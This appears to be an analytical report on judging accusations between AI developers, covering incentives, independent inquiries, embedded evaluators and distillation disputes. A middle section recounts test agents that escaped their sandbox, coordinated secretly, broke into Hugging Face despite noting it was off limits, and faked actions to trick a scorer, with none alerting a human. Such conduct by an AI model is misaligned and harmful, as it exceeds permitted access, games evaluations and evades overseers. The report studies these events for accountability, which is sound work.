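Developers may also stay silent because a scandal at one company could bring regulation for all of them. This motive looks weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic ask for regulation, but they seem to want to set its terms. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the companies aren't asking for more oversight from CAISI and would rather choose their own evaluators. Developers have also begun to cooperate, and companies that need each other's help have less reason to criticise each other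 in public. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

Often, though, rivals stay silent because they don't know about the unsafe conduct. In September, for example, the evaluation lab Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, which no competitor is known to have suspected.

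### How much to discount

A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount an accusation because of these motives. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that Northgate stopped monitoring N-2. The table shows, for each of three invented competitors, how an accusation or silence would change that estimate.

| Competitor | Accuses if the charge is true | Accuses if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate after an accusation | After silence |
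|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Careful | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% | 12% |
| Poorly informed and reluctant | 5% | 1% | 5 | 56% | 19% |

The eager competitor accuses its rival at almost every opportunity, so its accusation raises the reader's estimate of the chance of a real breach only from 20% to 27%. The careful competitor misses half of all real breaches but rarely makes a false accusation, so its accusation raises that estimate from 20% to 71%.

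Silence about Northgate is quite reassuring when it comes from a company that attacks at every opportunity. But real frontier developers are probably closest to the third row, because they see little of each other's work and have several reasons to keep quiet about what they do see. Their silence lowers the reader's probability only from 20% to 19%, which is almost no evidence of safety, even though an accusation from one of them would deserve attention.

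Nobody knows these rates for a real company, but its record can help in estimating them. A developer that has accused several rivals, turned out to be right and corrected its mistakes belongs nearer the second row, while one that attacks a competitor before every product launch belongs in the first.

A competitor's incentives are a reason to doubt only the claims that rest on its word. Readers could look for Grok 4's system card themselves, so it didn't matter who pointed out that the model had none.

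### When nobody can check the claim

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what a listener can learn from someone who knows more, wants something slightly different and can say anything at no cost. In their standard example, the fact in question is a number m between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here m can stand for how serious Northgate's breach is. A competitor knows m, and a regulator, who doesn't, chooses how strongly to respond, y. Each side wants to keep its own loss small:

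regulator's loss = (y − m)²

competitor's loss = (y − m − b)²

The regulator wants a response that fits the breach. The competitor wants one that is stronger by b, its bias.

Honest reporting of exact numbers can't last, because if the regulator believed every number, the competitor would add b to each one, the regulator would learn to subtract it, and the competitor would add more. A rough message can still be credible. With b = 0.1, the competitor can credibly report whether the breach is minor (m below 0.3) or serious (m above 0.3), and the regulator responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. At m = 0.3, the competitor would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between them. It prefers the weaker response when m is lower and the stronger one when m is higher, so it gains nothing by lying.

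The number of different messages, N, that the competitor can credibly send is limited by its bias:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

A bias of 0.05 allows three messages. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the regulator learns nothing. (The original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected. The theorem itself was right.)

This explains why outsiders learn so little from a word like "reckless". With a bias of 0.1, it would cover everything from 0.3 to 1. A developer's praise for its own safety is even less informative. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture contrasts the biased adviser, who can be partly credible, with a job applicant who says he is a good worker, as every applicant would.

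The model's conditions hold only partly between AI developers. As in the model, outsiders usually can't check a claim about a rival's training or internal use of a model. But unlike in the model, a false accusation can bring a lawsuit or a counter-accusation, which makes real accusations somewhat more credible than they would be in the model. Two other differences make them less credible. The competitor may not know m either, and the public can see that two companies compete but can't measure the bias b, so readers who underestimate it will believe too much.

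### When rivals can prove what they say

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out the truth when information is verifiable, meaning that people can hide it but can't fake it.

"Relying on the Information of Interested Parties", a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found that a sceptical and well-informed listener may not need competing parties to learn the truth. If a developer could easily show its monitoring log and doesn't, such a listener assumes that the log is bad, because a company with a good log would have shown it. Less sophisticated listeners can still learn the truth if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

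Either Northgate or its accuser seems to have a reason to want the truth known, Northgate if monitoring was on and the competitor if it was off. But that party must also be able to prove it, and only Northgate has the log. If monitoring was on, Northgate can release the log to clear itself, unless confidentiality prevents it. If monitoring was off, Northgate can keep the log private, so rivalry is better at clearing innocent developers than at catching guilty ones.

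Competitors have no incentive to expose a fault they share. If neither company monitors its internal models, for example, neither wants that known, so the public depends on employees, victims and outside evaluators to reveal it.

Rivalry should be most useful for checking accusations about released models. A competitor can run a test and publish it, the accused developer can rerun it, and both want to win the same customers. Rivalry is a poor check on training and internal use, where most of the limits proposed in 2026 would apply.

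### The statements around Anthropic's listing

The day before trading began, Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic was safe. This should hardly change anyone's mind, because he could have said the same about any competitor, safe or not.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised and published the same day, deserves more attention. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. Its signatories include people with commercial interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, was advising xAI on safety when he defended the company over Grok 4 in 2025. But most of the best-known signatories are professors who apparently have no commercial interest, such as the economist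 Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the coalition also includes people who want AI built as fast as possible. Safety campaigners and these accelerationists rarely agree, so one shared motive is less likely to explain why both signed, although each group may dislike Anthropic for its own reasons. At least 80 people had signed by 18 November, but they signed one text based largely on the same public facts, so their signatures amount to far fewer than 80 separate pieces of evidence.

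The timing of the accusation is weak evidence of motive, because publishing on the eve of a listing does the most damage to the company but also warns investors when they most need it. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, so investors don't seem to have heeded the warning.

CAIS made three specific charges, and readers can check most of them without trusting anyone:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage. Mint reports that the filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, said that Anthropic boasts of this "in private", but this passage at least is in a public document.
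- Anthropic weakened its safety policy. It did, in February, but hardly "quietly", as the statement claims, since its chief scientist explained the change to TIME.
- Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Readers should discount this until they see evidence from legislators or lobbying records.

Even if all three are true, they don't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". That could be true of even the most careful developer if it were also the furthest ahead. Anthropic answers that it wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

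Warnings from a company's own staff generally deserve more trust than warnings from outside rivals. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. Someone with that much in shares loses money by alarming investors. In late November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Axios cited more than two dozen sources, but readers can't tell how many of them owned shares or had tested the models.

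### The charge that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the danger

Uljan Sharka of the European developer Domyn accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of inventing danger, whereas most accusers say that a rival hides it. In September 2026 he told VandeHei that AI progress has plateaued and that the two companies train models to behave alarmingly, then pass them off as autonomous. He thinks the warnings are meant to prop up the companies' valuations before they go public, and to win a delay that gives them time to build AI that matches their claims.

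Sharka has a strong motive to say this. Domyn, recently valued at $2 billion, sells AI systems that customers own and control, and the EU chose it to build an open-source frontier model. Domyn would benefit if customers stopped believing that OpenAI and Anthropic had uniquely powerful technology. Sharka would probably make the charge whether or not it was true, so he resembles the eager competitor in the table. His word alone should raise a reader's estimate that the charge is true from 20% to about 27%.

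He offered little evidence beyond his own years of building such systems, which he called "digital books" that do what people tell them to. The companies replied that their fears come from private tests and from models he has never seen, but outsiders can't check that reply either.

Other evidence counts against him. Hugging Face found OpenAI's agents in its own systems, and an Australian government agency confirmed the flaw that another OpenAI model had used. A plateau is hard to reconcile with the finding by METR, which doesn't sell AI models, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

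A weaker version of Sharka's claim, that companies exaggerate the dangers of their models, is more plausible. Some alarming test results depend on how researchers set up the scenario. For example, Anthropic changed its blackmail test to make it work for o3 and o4-mini. A company could sincerely fear its models and still exaggerate by publicising its most dramatic results. To show that executives are lying, Sharka would need evidence that they don't believe their own warnings, such as internal messages, and VandeHei reports none.

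A company can also exaggerate one danger and hide another. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms, such as the military use of AI. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that, according to independent researchers, OpenAI knew about further incidents with escaped agents and did not disclose them.

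### Whether safety warnings serve the largest companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He means that the company frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open-source models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sides mostly with Amodei. Kahn compares AI rules to food safety rules, which he grants are easier for big restaurant chains to follow, but he notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

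The laws passed so far support Amodei on this point. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, which spares most start-ups. Anthropic's proposals for federal law are harder to defend. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden many state laws, and doubts that it was clearly better than passing nothing.

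Warnings can also help large companies even if no new law follows. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are building a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chipmakers. Exempting small companies from regulation doesn't prevent this, because investors may avoid a small developer even if it is exempt. Competition from open models gives the large companies a growing reason to want such a moat. Hürriyet Daily News reported that open models handled more than half of the text at Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, in August 2026, up from 13% in April.

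Altman has made a similar charge against Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a few organisations access to Claude Mythos, saying the model was too good at finding security flaws. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relayed a Business Insider report. By August, OpenAI was saying that its own unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks. That makes Anthropic's caution about Mythos look more reasonable, although a cynic could say both warnings were marketing.

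The companies' best reply is that they have accepted disadvantages themselves. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing to 2027, citing safety, and the company has paused training more than once. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. A late model could be expensive for Anthropic, because models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter. It also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors.

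A delay that sets a company back is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less likely to accept it. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing incidents that would have pressured any company to respond. The postponed listing is better evidence, but a company might also postpone because the stock market is unstable, and Sharka could say the extra time fits his theory. Anthropic's delay is perhaps the strongest example because no security incident forced it, though smaller-scale research has continued. But *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to list their shares within the same fortnight in June.

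The delays make it hard to believe that the warnings are only marketing, but they don't show that the warnings are accurate or that the rules these companies prefer are good. They are even weaker evidence for an accusation against a particular rival, because a company that sincerely fears AI may be too quick to think badly of its competitors.

### Questions to ask about any accusation

- Can a stranger check the main fact? If so, check it first. The accuser's motives then matter very little.
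- How could the accuser know? A claim about what happens inside another company needs a source.
- Would it have said the same thing if the charge were false? Its earlier accusations, and whether it corrected the wrong ones, are the best guide.
- What does it gain if people believe the charge, and what does it lose if the charge turns out to be wrong? An accuser that has promised to publish corrections has more to lose.
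- Does it do the same thing itself? If so, readers may think less of the accuser, but the rival may still be guilty.
- Is the charge about conduct or about motives? "Northgate's monitoring was off" needs a log. "Northgate lied about it" also needs evidence of what its executives knew.
- Who else would know, and do they have a reason to keep quiet? A rival that owns shares in the accused is a poor witness to its innocence.
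- What could the accused show if it were innocent, and has anyone asked for it?

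## Checking an accusation independently

Northgate's monitoring log would settle the charge against it. But Northgate won't want a competitor to read the log, and readers can't rely on either company's summary, so an independent investigator has to examine it. How far readers can trust the investigator's finding depends mostly on who chose the question, which records the investigator saw and who could edit the result.

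### The order of a fair inquiry

1. Preserve the records. Many computer systems delete old logs automatically, so Northgate should copy N-2's logs, the monitoring system's settings and staff messages about them before anyone argues about what they mean.
2. Fix the question. "Was live monitoring running on N-2 throughout June?" has an answer, and "Is Northgate safe?" doesn't. Northgate shouldn't choose the question alone, because it could pick one that it expects to pass.
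3. Grant access. The investigator needs the original records, a way to test whether they are complete, and private interviews with the staff who ran the system.
4. Hear the accused. Northgate should see the draft and have a fixed time to correct it. If the investigator rejects a correction, readers should be able to see both versions.
5. Publish the finding, with the investigator's confidence in it and a list of what the inquiry left out. This should happen even if the finding clears Northgate, since the accuser may have already damaged its reputation.

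Northgate should supply the June log, name the people who could switch monitoring off, and disclose any alerts the monitoring produced and how staff responded. If it thinks its framework didn't require monitoring, it should quote the clause and explain its reading. Accused companies often reply without providing this kind of evidence or explanation.

| Reply | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|
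| "Other developers do it too." | Whether Northgate did it |
| "Our accuser is a competitor." | Whether the competitor is right |
| "Nobody was hurt." | Whether Northgate broke the rule |
| "We have since improved our monitoring." | Whether it was on in June |
| "Outside experts have reviewed our safety." | Whether they looked at N-2's monitoring |

Some of these replies can still matter when a regulator chooses a penalty. For example, if all developers leave their internal models unmonitored, punishing only Northgate would be unfair, and a rule covering every developer would do more good.

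### How two companies found they were investigating the same attack

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test of how much outsiders can establish about events inside a frontier developer. That month OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which AI agents try to attack flawed software, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

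Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model the attacker had used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at first they saw no link to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff made the connection on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

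Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account that the agents had used. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail. It is also the best evidence in the case, because two companies with separate records are very unlikely to find the same stolen credentials, server and account by coincidence.

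Neither company could have established all this alone. Hugging Face could prove the break-in but couldn't name the culprit, while OpenAI had the culprit's records but hadn't realised they belonged to this attack. OpenAI's public admission on 21 July avoided a long dispute over who was responsible. The charge against Northgate is harder to check because Northgate denies it, and the hospital's logs show an attack but not whether anyone at Northgate was watching.

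A company may also need to correct an early admission. OpenAI (2026) first described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", then said a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. In the same update, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services. Investigators should therefore keep a copy of each version of a company's statement.

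### What the outside investigators saw

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

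The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour.

The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI provided about 80 at first and about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew a random sample of the agents' messages and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the agent for only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6, then checked about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

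On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. This time they matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, though in a few cases they could identify only a likely author. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to almost 100%. Because many transcripts had gaps, Wijk and colleagues estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

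Any inquiry that relies on records chosen by the accused should include a check like this one. It needs only a second source to sample from, in this case the agents' own message board. OpenAI deserves credit for repeating the check, accepting an embarrassing result and inviting the investigators back. If the investigators had stopped after two visits, their report would have had to warn of large gaps.

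### What they found, and how sure they were

About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research prototype ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, ran nearly all the rest. Agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits but continued. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

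The investigators and OpenAI disagreed about why the agents broke in. In July OpenAI said it was to steal the test's solutions, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it was mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. Many agents already had the answer but expected the scorer to reject it because they had obtained it by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got the answer.

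OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) moves partway towards the investigators' view. It still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver, but accepts that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents attacking. The evidence supports a mixture of motives. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better wouldn't have stopped an agent that was after the scorer.

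Those counts came from an AI model, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. Most transcripts were very long, and no team could have read them all in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators didn't catch the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a better choice for at least part of the work, though OpenAI might not have let its transcripts leave the company.

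Some of the evidence was also false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked actions to test a method for fooling the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. So even complete access to a company's records may not be enough to check an accusation if the company's own AI systems can alter them.

### What the inquiry left out

METR and Redwood investigated what OpenAI's agents did, but an accusation of unsafe conduct against the company would mostly concern what its staff did. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded events before 26 June and after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and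 collaboration* (2026) give the start as 7 July, when nearly all the transcripts begin. Either start date excludes the warnings that OpenAI received in May.

Those warnings are the strongest evidence of carelessness, and OpenAI disclosed them itself:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the team on call advised that they needn't stop it.
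- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the server that supplied them with software. They repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers handling the incident didn't know how significant the message board was.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that OpenAI failed to notice or act on several signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them should have triggered an earlier response, and that the monitors it used on many training runs weren't running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitoring.

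OpenAI's admissions are believable because they hurt the company, and California has since sued over the same failures. But no independent investigator has publicly confirmed that the list of failures is complete. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to help its lawyers. METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and verifying it wasn't part of their job.

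OpenAI also had some control over what the investigators published. It could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although the private report had more than 100. The investigators could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that the text didn't acknowledge, and they stated that it hadn't. This safeguard is useful because the company knows readers will hear about an improper cut.

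Investigators who depend on invitations also have a reason to be polite. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during editing, but they stand by their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, by law if necessary.

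### How American air-accident inquiries differ

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates air crashes in the United States. It usually makes the manufacturer a "party" to the inquiry because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The manufacturer's engineers help gather facts, but they don't take part in the analysis or write the report. The company can propose its own conclusions, which the Board can reject. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party.

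The investigation needed OpenAI's expertise on its own systems, just as a crash inquiry needs the aircraft maker's. But OpenAI also decided the period under investigation, agreed the questions and could delete passages, which no aircraft maker can do in a crash inquiry. The NTSB decides these things itself and can subpoena records.

Federal law also keeps the Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from an inquiry. A similar rule for AI incidents would reduce the kind of risk OpenAI took by publishing so much. Victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case with other evidence.

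An airliner crash is hard to hide, but an AI accident board would learn of an incident inside a developer only if someone reported it. The board would therefore also need a strict reporting law or people already inside the company.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert to whom a developer gives access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make them compulsory and cited bank supervision as a model, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Bank supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff.

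On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced that it was bringing in outside researchers to evaluate its models' safety. TheWrap reported that they include teams from METR and from Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. Press reports of the announcement didn't explain who would pay the researchers, what they would see or whether they could publish without permission.

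Evaluators already working inside a developer could cover what the August inquiry left out. An evaluator who read OpenAI's security alerts on 27 June, for example, could have asked why the test was still running. Evaluators would need the same access as employees to do this. In August, METR and Redwood couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. Official testers have also lacked this access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI couldn't verify the final version of that model's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

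METR had already tried something close to embedding. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read unpublished evidence. One tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a malicious Claude might secretly run copies of itself, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The companies could decide which of their unpublished evidence appeared in the report, but METR said they had "no editorial control". The project assessed what AI agents could get away with, not whether each company kept its promises.

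METR's refusal to take payment removes one source of pressure, but a company can still stop inviting it to do evaluations. American banks pay fees that fund much of their supervision, but they can't dismiss their supervisors, which limits the harm this funding can do. Evaluators of AI developers would be in a similar position if a law required their presence and a regulator appointed them.

Giving evaluators more access also increases security risk. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents involving outside attackers, who in one case stole a key to the account it uses for public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator with an employee's access to several frontier developers would be an attractive target for anyone who wants to steal those developers' models. Developers can reasonably insist that evaluators work on company computers, as METR and Redwood did,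 but the security risk doesn't justify limiting what evaluators may conclude.

None of the announced arrangements is known to let evaluators examine a rival's accusation, though evaluators would be well placed to do so. An evaluator inside Northgate could read the June log in an hour and report that monitoring was on, that it was off, or that the records are insufficient to tell. Developers would have to agree in advance that evaluators may answer such questions and publish the answers, along with any refusal by the company to hand over the log. They would also need to limit the number of questions rivals could raise against each other, perhaps by requiring the accuser to cite a specific rule and date.

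The same evaluator may work inside both the accuser and the accused, as METR has at OpenAI and Anthropic. It would know how the two companies' monitoring compares, but it would risk losing access to whichever company it ruled against. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning the question to a different evaluator.

### Why perplexity would not settle a dispute

Companies could avoid some disputes if they measured their models in the same way. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for its proposed capability thresholds, and calls it the nearest thing to an IQ for models. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, concedes that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

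Part of this problem has a simple solution, which is to average a model's loss over characters instead of tokens:

loss per character = −(1/C) · Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here C is the number of characters in the text. If two models each have a total loss of 500 on a page of 1,000 characters, both score 0.5 per character, even if they divide the page into different numbers of tokens.

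Choosing the text is harder. Outsiders can't rerun a test on OpenAI's private code, and a model may score too well on a public text because it saw that text in training. A neutral body could run every model on a secret collection of text, but developers would have to give it the probabilities behind each model's predictions, which they often withhold from customers.

Companies normally want their models to look as capable as possible, but if capability were limited, a developer near the limit would gain from a worse score. It could submit a weaker version of its model, so the neutral body would need to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company uses.

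Even an honestly reported score would leave out much of what made the agents dangerous in July. OpenAI describes the research prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it had trained the prototype to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. A perplexity test run before that training might not have distinguished the two models.

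## Accusations by governments against foreign developers

METR and Redwood Research could study OpenAI's agents because OpenAI gave them access. A government that accuses a foreign developer rarely gets such access. Its courts can't easily force the developer to hand over records, and some of the government's own evidence may come from spies.

The largest dispute of this kind is about distillation, or copying a model by training on its outputs without permission. American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers do it on a huge scale. The accusers often add that the copies are dangerous, but that claim needs separate evidence because copying isn't unsafe in itself.

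### What American companies published

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported 24,000 accounts. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, though Lawfare noted that the attack Google cited involved only 100,000 queries.

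Anthropic gave some of its reasons for blaming these companies. TechInformed reports that data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is good evidence of who was involved if Anthropic interpreted the data correctly. When Anthropic launched a new model, the accounts it attributed to MiniMax moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. This is weaker evidence, because many honest customers also want the newest model. MiniMax and Moonshot together account for over 16 million exchanges, so DeepSeek, the best known of the three, can have made only a small share of the total.

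Anthropic kept its logs private. They contain personal data, and publishing them would show copiers how to avoid detection. Without the logs, however, outsiders can't confirm the match. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that the three companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

In June Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges since April. That averages about 1,150 per account, or at most a few dozen a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The individual requests also looked innocuous (Osmonbekov, 2026). The case against Alibaba therefore depends on the links between the accounts, which only Anthropic can see.

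By September Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The increase could come from more copying, better detection or a longer counting period.

On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working text it hides from customers. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI did not claim that Moonshot ordered the attempt or was behind all of it.

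Moonshot had already said in July that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not because of distillation. Even if that is true, Moonshot's staff could still have collected outputs from American models.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from.

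For most of the companies, the advisory names the American models they allegedly copied, so readers can at least check whether the dates fit. For example, it alleges that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used the data only late in training. That timing is plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks.

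The alleged dates of DeepSeek's copying conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies allege that DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But at least eight of the 12 came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. Two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the alleged copying had ended. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and got the end date wrong.

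Moonshot's list has problems too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that allows people to train other models on its output. It also counts one Google image model twice, once under its official name and once under its nickname, Nano Banana.

These mistakes make the advisory easier to dismiss, though they don't clear anyone it accuses. The agencies' attribution section contains no logs or sources that could make up for the mistakes. An outside expert with a list of release dates could have caught most of them before publication.

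The best public evidence of copying comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and The Straits Times published its findings on 17 November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip*. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller models.

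Anyone can read these papers, so they are much harder to dispute than a count taken from secret logs. They show that distilling American models is common in China and that researchers do it fairly openly. They don't prove the allegations of fake accounts or proxies. Distillation isn't illegal, although it can breach a developer's terms of use. It also happens outside China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

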